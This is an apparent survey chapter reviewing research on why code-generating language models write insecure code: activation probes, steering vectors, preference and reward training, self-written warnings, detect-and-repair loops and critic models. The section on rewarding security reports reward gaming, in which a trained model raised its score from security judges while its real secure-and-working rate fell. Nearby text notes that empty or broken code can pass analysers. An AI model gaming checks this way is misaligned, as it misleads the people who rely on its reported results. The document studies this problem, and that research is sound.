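In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small changes to the *CWEval* prompts and trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which versions would lead to secure, working code. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a model leave out a check for path traversal.

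Probes scored a successful prompt above an unsuccessful one an average of 75% of the time for flaws caused by missing input checks, and 67% for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. Guessing would give 50%. So the model contains some information about the outcome before it writes the code. But a probe could detect that the model is about to write a short function without checks even if nothing in the model represents that as dangerous. Part of the signal may also reflect whether the code will work at all.

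### How much steering improved the code

Wendlinger and colleagues tested the Python vector on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in Python and C/C++. They added the vector at a single layer, which they chose with the (A)-or-(B) test. The table gives the secure-and-working rate.

| Model | Steered towards insecure code | No steering | Steered towards secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
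| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Every model improved, though StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. DeepSeek gives the best evidence that the vector affects security, because applying the vector in either direction changed its results as expected. The share of its working programs that were secure also rose from 60% to 65%.

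The evidence from Llama 3.1 is much weaker, although most of the layer analysis used that model. Its gain came mainly from writing more working code. The secure share of working programs rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%, and steering towards insecure code did not lower the secure-and-working rate. On *CWEval*, steering raised the secure-and-working rate of the four models tested by 1 to 3 percentage points.

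### A failure in the last layer

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, which Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues released in April 2026, gives a different account. Models that wrote insecure code correctly identified and explained the vulnerability when asked directly, and the paper concludes that they do not lack knowledge. As with other tests of self-review, the strength of this evidence depends on whether the same models also judge secure code to be secure.

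*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) proposes that a conflict inside the network causes the insecure output. In this account, the early layers register the risky pattern, but this information has no effect in the middle layers, and at the last layer the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted output outweighs it. In experiments on five models from three families and six types of vulnerability, using a separate steering vector for each type reduced insecure output by up to 74%.

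The 74% figure is the largest reduction, so it shouldn't be read as typical. The explanation is also incomplete because secure code is often formatted just as well as insecure code. For example, `find_placeholders` is no less fluent than `find_joined`. If the last layer favours the insecure version, this may be because programmers write it more often and likelihood training favours common code.

Sandoval argues that training models on more secure code addresses the wrong problem. But Sandoval also warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026) that researchers may only partly locate a failure, and that other unsafe behaviour may involve more than one layer.

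### Why the studies disagree about layers

Sandoval places the failure in the last layer, but Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering late layers hardly worked. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every layer of five code models and found a third pattern. In four of the models, the signal of vulnerable code was strongest well before the last layer and then weakened.

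| Model | Depth of the strongest signal | Probe's confidence there | Confidence at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 29% | 99.9% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 30% | 66% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 71% | 80% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 88% | 88% |

These figures measure the probe's confidence rather than its accuracy, so a drop does not necessarily mean the information is gone. The differences between models are still large, even between two sizes of the same family, so some of the disagreement may be real, and there may be no single layer that matters in every model.

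Differences between models can't fully explain why the best layer varies. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For four types of vulnerability, their probes were most accurate at layers 9 to 11, somewhat earlier than the layers Wendlinger and colleagues found best for steering. For a fifth type, failing to check a website's security certificate properly, the probes were most accurate at the last layer.

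The best layer to steer probably depends on the task too. Wendlinger and colleagues chose their layers by how well steering changed a choice between two letters. The model may compute that choice by the middle of the network, in which case steering a later layer would have little effect. Writing a function requires many different decisions, and the best layer for those could be a different one.

Methods also differ, because reading information in a model is a separate operation from changing it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares two ways of reading the layers of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. For one group of concepts, unrelated to security, a trained probe was over 90% accurate at layer 5. Applying the model's own final conversion into tokens to each layer revealed nothing until layer 18. Information can thus be present long before it takes a form that affects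 the output directly, so the second method would miss information in the middle of a network that a probe could find.

The accounts of Sandoval and Wendlinger could therefore both be true. A vector added at layer 13 still passes through the last layer, and it may be much stronger than the model's own signal, so it could change the output even if the model's own signal at layer 13 normally has no effect. But steering works in the middle layers, which counts against the idea that the failure can only be repaired in the last layer.

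### Readable information that the model does not use

Yan and Yao tested directly whether the parts of a model that contain security information are the parts that influence its code. They had Llama answer each prompt many times and used CodeQL to label each program secure or insecure. This gave 4,260 pairs of one secure and one insecure program from the same prompt. Probes on whole layers predicted the label with 71–87% accuracy, depending on the type of vulnerability.

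They also trained probes on the model's 1,024 attention heads. For each type of vulnerability, they took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and switched them off one at a time by setting their output to zero. After each change, they measured how much more likely the model was to write the secure program than the insecure one.

A head's probe accuracy was almost useless for predicting its influence. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.02, and the most influential head was never among the 60 with the most accurate probes.

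This result is limited because the researchers did not switch off the other 768 heads, and testing one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking of heads for that flaw may be mostly noise.

Yan and Yao found further evidence by steering the heads. Steering those with the best probes cut the share of programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting only from 55% to 53%, while steering the influential heads cut it to 18%. The choice of heads mattered much less for unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads data in a way that can run an attacker's code. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 65% to 24% with the first set of heads and to 20% with the second.

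When a model reviews code, it can also fail to use information that a probe can read from its activations. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) had three recent open models read functions from PrimeVul, the dataset of flawed functions and their repaired versions. A probe on the activations of GLM-5.3-Flash was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the three models, direct yes-or-no answers to the same prompt were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the probe.

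The probe's signal is weak but probably real. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it labelled both functions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. Random answers would produce these two outcomes equally often. A model that fails to find a flaw when asked may therefore still have relevant information.

But Lbath and Amini had trained the probe on 3,789 labelled pairs, an advantage the model didn't have when it gave its own answers. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from learning to combine clues, rather than from a judgement already present in the model.

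### What a probe may be detecting

A probe learns whatever separates its examples. If the insecure programs use `pickle` and the secure ones use `json`, the probe only has to detect those words. In the password example, the name MD5 could explain much of the result. The two versions of `read_file` would be a harder test, because they use the same functions and differ by one slash.

Real repairs are often closer to this harder case. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on pairs of C programs, each consisting of a vulnerable program and its repaired version. They compared the two versions along a difference-in-means direction. From layer 3 to layer 23, the vulnerable version was further towards the vulnerable end in 87–88% of pairs. This fell to 70% at the last layer.

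Probes did much worse when classifying one program at a time. The best result was about 65% on the measure Sternfeld and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%. The two findings are consistent because programs differ from each other far more than a program differs from its repaired version. If a probe scores one vulnerable program 9 and its repaired version 8, and scores another such pair 4 and 3, it orders both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates both vulnerable programs from both repaired ones.

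Probes were better at telling types of vulnerability apart, typically scoring about 88%. This resembles how a crude reviewer might name path traversal whenever a function opens a file. The activations indicate what the code does more clearly than whether it is safe.

The prompts of Wendlinger and colleagues showed Llama the insecure and repaired versions side by side, which may have made the security difference much easier to represent. A model writing code has no repaired version to compare with its own. Their vector therefore shows that Llama can represent the contrast when it is given both versions, but not that it makes the same comparison while writing a single function.

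Melo and colleagues checked that code length did not explain their result. They acknowledge that the direction may still partly reflect how edited code differs from the original. Comparing the direction with ordinary clean-up edits would help test this, but they found too few suitable examples in C.

### Does steering release knowledge or add a preference?

Under Chen and colleagues' definition, changing a model's internals is a legitimate way to show that it can do something. There is a good argument for this when the change is steering. A vector computed from 50 pairs of programs can hardly contain instructions for writing a safe database query in a new web application, so if the steered model writes one, it must already have had the ability.

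In an example from Wendlinger and colleagues, Llama built an SQL query by joining strings when steered one way and used placeholders when steered the other. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions insert different numbers of values, so they can't both fit the same table. But it shows that the model had the placeholder syntax available.

Being able to write the secure version is different from recognising that the other version is insecure. Steering may simply make the model favour certain functions or words. This is easiest to see at the very end of the network. Let W be the matrix that turns the final activations a into a score for each possible token. If researchers add the vector there, the scores become

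W(a + αv) = Wa + αWv

apart from a rescaling step that many models apply. The extra term αWv does not depend on the program. It raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others by the same amount at every step. A large drop in insecure code could therefore come from a fixed preference for safer-looking tokens. A vector added earlier can have different effects in different contexts, because the remaining layers process it together with everything else.

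Huang and colleagues show how effective it can be to favour some tokens over others. Their system, DeepGuard, fine-tunes a model using information from several layers. As the model writes, the system also favours tokens that were more common in secure training code and discourages those more common in insecure code. In one case it discouraged `f`, the prefix for a Python string with inserted values, and favoured `subprocess`, a module for running other programs.

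| Version of Seed-Coder-8B | Secure and working |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8% |
| Full DeepGuard system | 80.7% |
| Without the token preference | 61.5% |
| With a preference of the same strength for every prompt | 66.9% |

The security gain disappeared without the token preference. The preference helped most when DeepGuard strengthened it for prompts with riskier security scores, so information from the activations did contribute. But the preference also made the fine-tuned model worse at ordinary programming problems, lowering its HumanEval score from 79.6% to 72.1%.

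The results of Yan and Yao partly fit the same explanation. Their best method steered the model towards both secure code and correct code. It cut the share of programs with detected deserialisation flaws from 65% to zero and raised the share of working code from 59% to 94%. In the training pairs for this flaw, the repair nearly always replaced the same kind of unsafe function, and a simple preference could reproduce that change. For path traversal, where repairs varied more, the vulnerable share fell only from 33% to 30%, and less of the code worked.

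Cross-site scripting fits this pattern less well. The vulnerable share fell from 55% to 4%, although the model usually fixed the code by adding a check rather than swapping one function for another. These are best-case figures because the researchers chose the settings using the test questions themselves, and most types had only 51 questions. With settings chosen on separate data, the method still beat the unsteered model for four of the five types.

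Yan and Yao also found that written security hints shifted the model's activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the steering vector. Steering therefore has a different effect from a written reminder, and its success doesn't show that the model wrote insecure code for lack of one.

Steering only when a probe detects a risk is one way to limit a blanket preference. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a method that checks the model's activations before each token and adds a correction only if they indicate vulnerable code. The method improved the security of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code by 8.9% and the model's HumanEval score by 2.1%. The HumanEval gain suggests that it does less harm to ordinary code than steering at every token, although it can still miss risks or correct safe code when its probes are wrong.

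A more direct test would use tasks where a typical warning sign is harmless. For example, MD5 is unsafe for storing passwords but adequate for detecting accidental damage to a file. If steering makes a model use the information it has about risk, the model should avoid MD5 for passwords but could still use it for file checks. If steering only makes the model less likely to use MD5 in general, the model would avoid it in both tasks.

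Another useful experiment would remove the security direction from the activations while the model reviews code, and again while it writes code. If both abilities declined, that would be evidence that they depend on the same information. Yan and Yao's work on attention heads covers only writing. Outside researchers can't run such tests on closed models because they have no access to the activations. The steering experiments by Wendlinger, Huang, and Yan and Yao all used models with at most 16 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much more capable models now used as coding agents.

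## Training and review methods that use the model's own knowledge

If a model writes insecure code despite having the knowledge to avoid it, a reminder about security, a request to check its work or a little training should be enough to get secure code, because the model would not have to learn anything new. If the model lacks that knowledge, these measures should achieve little unless they also add outside information.

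Like steering, methods for making code safer test whether models have knowledge they don't use. The results count only if the code still works.

### What preference training and unit tests reward

Preference training can only discourage a flaw that someone notices. A rater comparing `find_joined` with `find_placeholders` might see that both work and choose the one that is easier to read. If raters overlook the flaw, training may even favour it.

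There is little direct evidence on how often raters overlook vulnerabilities, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) provides some indirect evidence. It reports that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise other models' answers, found hundreds of errors in answers from ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, though most of those answers did not involve code.

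Rewards from unit tests also miss vulnerabilities that the tests don't check for. Some reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at a task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt passes the tests, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from the task, even if half the programs are vulnerable.

Tests can also push a model away from secure code when the secure version is harder to get right. For instance, an extra check on a file name might reject a name that the function should accept.

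### Rewarding security directly

An obvious remedy is to include security in the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes this formula:

reward = 0.6 × (share of unit tests passed) + 0.4 × (security score)

The security score comes from the static analyser Bandit and is 1 if Bandit finds nothing wrong. Suppose `find_joined` passes every test. If Bandit gives it a security score of 0, its reward is 0.6, compared with 1 for `find_placeholders`, so training favours the secure version. If Bandit misses the flaw, both functions receive a reward of 1.

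A function that does nothing earns 0.4 because Bandit finds no flaw in it, while one that passes 60% of its tests but has a security score of 0 earns 0.36. In the pilot experiment, Bandit found no problem in any program, so they all had the same security score.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes SecCoderX, which uses a trained model to assess code security. Unit tests would be impractical for a large and varied set of tasks, so the system compares the structure and length of new code with those of a reference program. It penalises very short code because an empty program would always count as safe. However, similar structure is only weak evidence that a program works, since a single wrong operator can break it.

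*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how such rewards fail. It reports training the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with rewards that combined unit tests with different security scores. One score came from a static analyser and another from SecCodePRM, the security judge mentioned earlier.

With either judge's score alone, the smaller model's reward kept rising while its secure-and-working rate on new tasks eventually fell. The model probably learned to satisfy the judge without making its code safer. Using both judges together did not solve the problem, with secure-and-working rates of only 38.0% for the smaller model and 56.9% for the larger one. Adding a score based on running the code made the training more reliable.

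### Learning from a secure and an insecure version

Another approach shows the model two versions of the same function and trains it to prefer the secure one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let s be the secure version, u the insecure version and x the prompt. Write π for the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of the original model. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(s | x) / π₀(s | x)) − log(π(u | x) / π₀(u | x))])

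where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. The loss falls when the secure version becomes more likely relative to the insecure one.

Suppose a model writes `find_placeholders` 40% of the time, `find_joined` 50% of the time and something else 10% of the time. The table compares two possible results of training, with β = 0.1. The last column gives −log π(s | x), the loss for likelihood training on the secure version alone.

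| Model | Secure version | Insecure version | Something else | DPO loss | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| Trained model A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.585 | 0.223 |
| Trained model B | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.545 | 1.609 |

Model A is clearly the better result, but model B has the lower DPO loss. Model B writes the secure version half as often as the original model did, and most of its output is neither version. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it only compares the two functions in the pair. Likelihood training favours model A but never shows the model which version to avoid.

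DPO and likelihood training also differ in which tokens they train the model on. The repaired version of `read_file` is identical to the flawed one until the added slash, so the tokens before the slash have the same probability in both versions and cancel out of the DPO loss. Likelihood training would adjust the model on all of these tokens, most of which it would probably have written anyway.

Real pairs also differ in variable names, comments and layout, and DPO can learn from those differences too. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* therefore calls DPO a blunt tool for flaws that depend on a few tokens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces an alternative, localized preference optimisation, which applies the preference only to the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure versions. It also adds a likelihood term for the secure code,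 which would penalize model B.

According to the survey, this method reduced security issues by 19–40% and improved general code quality by 3–10%. But the training data was distilled from another model and included explanations of each weakness, so the improvement could come from new knowledge as well as better use of what the model already knew.

Preference training may also not be necessary. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) proposes that for some goals, such as correct and secure code, fine-tuning on good examples is enough and DPO adds little or may do harm.

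### SVEN, SafeCoder and broken programs

Two earlier methods also train on secure and insecure code. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev's SVEN (2023) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a prefix, a small set of numbers that acts like extra tokens before the prompt. A prefix can store few new facts about security, so it is closer to a steering vector than to ordinary fine-tuning. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tunes the model on real vulnerability fixes, raising the probability of the corrected code and lowering that of the insecure tokens.

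Both methods improved security scores, but code could count as secure without working. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 71.9% of SVEN's programs were secure but only 29.1% were both secure and working. The original model would also have failed many of the tasks, so this gap alone doesn't show that SVEN made the code less likely to work.

Dai and colleagues compared models with and without each method on the same tasks. On one benchmark, using CodeLlama-7B, SVEN broke 69% of the programs that had originally been secure and working, and SafeCoder broke 73%. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SVEN broke 34% and SafeCoder broke 21%. These programs had no detected flaws, so the damage was not a side effect of repairing them.

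The researchers also read DeepSeek-Coder programs whose rating changed from working but insecure to secure but broken. In 75% of SVEN's 69 cases and 60% of SafeCoder's 20, the new version no longer contained the vulnerable code. In another quarter of SafeCoder's cases, the code was still vulnerable but the analysers missed it.

Dai and colleagues found the same problem with PromSec, which revises the prompt until an analyser no longer reports a flaw. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, PromSec improved the code's security results on two of the three analysers, but the share of programs that worked fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that were both secure and working fell from 32% to 24%.

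These results show that a higher security score doesn't prove that training brought out hidden knowledge. The models may still have had knowledge of security, because crude training can damage other abilities. The models are also old, and most are small. A more recent comparison, *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), still found that fixes often introduced new weaknesses and that no method worked for every model.

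### Warnings that the model writes for itself

Review methods can provide a cleaner test than training because they leave the model unchanged. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight models to list five vulnerabilities that might arise in a task, then gave it that list when it wrote the code. In a separate experiment, they gave the models only the official name of the weakness the task was designed to elicit.

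The table shows how often CodeQL found that weakness on one of the three benchmarks, SecCodePLT.

| Model | Task only | With its own list | With the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o's own list worked almost as well as the correct answer, which suggests the model already had most of the information it needed. CodeLlama 7B hardly improved even with the correct name. It may have lacked knowledge of the defence or been poor at following the instruction.

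The list of weaknesses helped GPT-4o even on tasks where it left out the right one. The rate fell from 17.6% to 8.2% on those tasks, and from 14.0% to 0.4% on tasks where the list included the right weakness. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model consider security at all.

A poor list can also make results worse. On another benchmark, SecurityEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3% when it used its own list, but did not change when it received the correct name.

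Yan and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so some of the drop in vulnerabilities could come from programs that no longer do the risky part of the task. Generated programs can fail often, as Dai and colleagues found when GPT-4o passed every test on only 9% of tasks from an extended version of SecCodePLT.

### Naming the relevant risk

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system that separates identifying risks from writing code. One model reads the task and predicts which CWE types could arise. BRACE then looks up the official descriptions and defences for those types and adds them to the prompt for the model that writes the code.

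They compared this with several alternatives, using four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the average share of programs judged safe.

| Help with the task | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| General request for secure code | 33.9% | 84.3% |
| Descriptions of randomly chosen weaknesses | 44.2% | Not tested |
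| Review and repair of the model's own draft | 54.9% | Not tested |
| Names of relevant weaknesses only | 88.0% | Not tested |
| Names, descriptions and defences | 91.2% | 95.4% |

A general request produced most of the improvement in the commercial models. The request didn't mention any particular flaw, so those models must have already had much of the necessary knowledge. The open models usually needed someone to name the risk, but naming it helped nearly as much as describing it in full.

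Fine-tuning the open models on secure code alone, with ordinary likelihood training, brought the average to 67.8%, so naming the risk worked better than training on hundreds of examples from the same dataset.

The safety judgements came from a small trained classifier, and no one tested whether these programs worked. When Xu and colleagues checked 142 programs by hand, they found that the classifier had judged 84% of them correctly. Some tasks explicitly asked for an unsafe function, such as C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. A model may have known the function was dangerous and used it because the user asked for it. In the published example, the "safe" program shortens the text that the user wanted copied.

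The improvement was smaller in tests that ran the code. Given ten attempts at each *CWEval* task, six open models produced at least one secure, working program for an average of 49.7% of tasks. This rose to 61.9% with a general request and 69.6% with BRACE. When Gemma 4 31B wrote *BaxBench* web applications, the share that were both secure and working rose from 33.8% to 37.3% with the general request and 42.2% with BRACE, while the share that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell from 65.9% to 62.0%.

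The four smaller open models also got some of the knowledge from outside, because Gemma 4 31B chose the risks for every model. Its first three choices included the exact weakness on 58% of the *CWEval* tasks, compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B and 9% for Gemma 3 4B. So a small model may be able to prevent a flaw but not recognise when it is likely. A useful control would let each model choose its own risks within the same system.

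### Detecting, repairing and testing again

A model can also write the code first and look for flaws afterwards. Yan and colleagues gave models CodeQL's warnings about their programs. On SecurityEval, the share of GPT-4o's programs with any detected vulnerability fell from 41.3% to 13.2%. Having GPT-4o explain each warning before repairing the code did not lower the share further. For Llama 3.1 8B, the raw warnings did not change the overall rate, and its own explanations raised it from 40.5% to 51.4%.

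These repairs show that GPT-4o could often respond correctly to a specific warning, not that it could have found the flaw without one. CodeQL also graded the results, so a repair could pass just by avoiding the pattern that CodeQL recognises.

In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tested repairs with real attacks and functional tests. The programs were model-written web applications for managing courses, in JavaScript, Python and PHP. ChatGPT-5 looked for vulnerabilities and repaired them, and then Cheng ran the tests. If any test failed, the model could try again, up to four attempts in total.

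When ChatGPT-5 had to repair a whole application, the JavaScript version passed on the first attempt, the Python version passed on the third, and the PHP version never passed. The model did better when it worked on one part at a time, such as discussions or quizzes. Nine of the 15 parts passed on the first attempt, and 13 passed within four.

Both parts that never passed were in PHP. The attacks stopped working after the first repair, but the functional tests kept failing. This may be another case where the repair stopped the attacks by breaking the features they targeted.

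For single files, most repairs by both ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 worked on the first attempt. However, the models received the name of the vulnerability and a working attack, so this part measures only whether they can repair a known flaw. The other two parts give better evidence of detection, because ChatGPT-5 was not told in advance which flaws the code contained.

In the earlier results from Siddiq and colleagues, models rarely repaired programs they had doubts about. Together, the findings suggest that repair is much easier when a model is given a specific warning and a small amount of code.

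### Warnings while the model is still reasoning

Recent models often draft code in their reasoning before giving the final answer. In one example from *SecReason*, a model has to build a web address from a user-supplied prefix and a trusted domain. Its reasoning lists `#` and `?` as invalid in the prefix, but its draft checks only for slashes and empty text. An attacker can therefore enter `evil.com#` and send the request to a different site. The model reviews the draft, finds the checks sufficient and delivers it unchanged.

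SecReason checks each statement in the model's draft reasoning against a set of rules as the model writes it. When a rule matches, the system pauses the model, inserts a warning that names the flaw and suggests a fix, and then lets the model continue reasoning.

The researchers tested SecReason on tasks where a model had written working but insecure code in at least one of five attempts. It raised the rate of code that was both secure and working from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, depending on the model and benchmark. Because the researchers selected tasks this way, the low starting rate does not represent performance on ordinary coding tasks.

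The warnings depended on external rules. Ready-made rules missed most of the flaws, so another model wrote new rules using insecure programs for the same tasks. In a separate check, rules written from half the tasks caught 97% of the insecure programs for those tasks but only 7% of those for the other half. The best results therefore show what the models can do when a nearly perfect detector identifies the flaws.

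Other conditions in the study say more about the models' own knowledge. This table combines the two benchmarks and gives the secure-and-working rate.

| Help during the task | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Ready-made rules, with warnings during reasoning | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| General prompt to write secure code and re-read it | 61.8% | 58.9% |
| Specially written rules, with warnings that suggest no fix | 60.3% | 62.4% |
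| Specially written rules, with full warnings | 80.5% | 88.3% |
| The same full warnings after the code is finished | 75.9% | 85.1% |

A general prompt that identified no specific flaws raised the rate of secure code by about 50 percentage points. Some improvement was likely on a second try because the tasks were chosen from those the models had failed, but this can't explain most of the rise, since about 80% or more of the unassisted attempts were insecure. On these short tasks, the models evidently knew how to write much safer code than they usually wrote.

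The general prompt worked as well as warnings that named the flaw but did not explain how to fix it. The suggested fixes added another 20 to 26 points. They may have supplied knowledge the models lacked or details the models would not have worked out alone.

Checkmarx reports that a reminder added only 1 to 8 points on larger tasks. The difference may come from the wording, the models or the much larger amount of code. It would be consistent with models knowing a standard defence but having trouble applying it in an unfamiliar project.

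The general prompt still left 187 working programs insecure, and the researchers read the model's reasoning for all of them. In 72% of cases, the model had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it omitted a defence because the user hadn't requested one or because another part of the system should provide it. In other cases it implemented the right defence incompletely, for example by blocking private network addresses but still following redirects to them.

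A model that decides against a defence is making a judgement about what the user wants, while an incomplete defence may come from a lack of skill. In the remaining 28%, the model reviewed unrelated risks and missed the flaw. These categories are approximate because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its code.

Timing affected how models handled false warnings about secure code. When researchers deliberately triggered these warnings during the reasoning, the models rejected them in 45% of the cases examined. When the warnings came after the code was finished, the models accepted them 75% of the time. Trying to remove harmless code sometimes broke the program. Warnings after the code was finished raised the share of broken programs by 5 to 11 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for warnings during the reasoning. This may be because models can more easily reassess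 a warning while they are still planning the code.

### Human reviewers and shared mistakes

Human review can help with both missed flaws and false alarms. To train CriticGPT, people inserted bugs into model-written code and described them, so each program had at least one known error. When the errors were the models' own rather than inserted, human judges preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human-written ones 63% of the time.

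CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. With its help, people found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. CriticGPT dates from 2024, and the study covered coding errors in general rather than vulnerabilities specifically.

A reviewer is less useful if it tends to miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. Suppose a model leaves a flaw in 30 of 100 programs, and a reviewer usually misses 20% of flaws. If the flaws the reviewer misses are unrelated to the ones the model tends to leave, about six remain. If the reviewer misses 60% of this model's flaws, 18 remain, even though it still misses only 20% in other code.

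Models seem to share weaknesses. Yan and colleagues listed the ten most common types of vulnerability for each of the eight models they tested, and the eight lists contained only 11 different types in total. Some overlap was inevitable because all the models attempted the same tasks, which targeted 21 types. Two models that write the same type of flaw can also miss different examples of it when reviewing code, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about review.

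Combining different kinds of checks should reduce the number of vulnerabilities that go undetected. In an example from Tessa and colleagues, code produced with SVEN loads untrusted data with the unsafe `pickle` module. CodeQL reported no vulnerability because it failed to track the data inside an error-handling block, but GPT-4o and Bandit, which uses simpler rules, both flagged the code.
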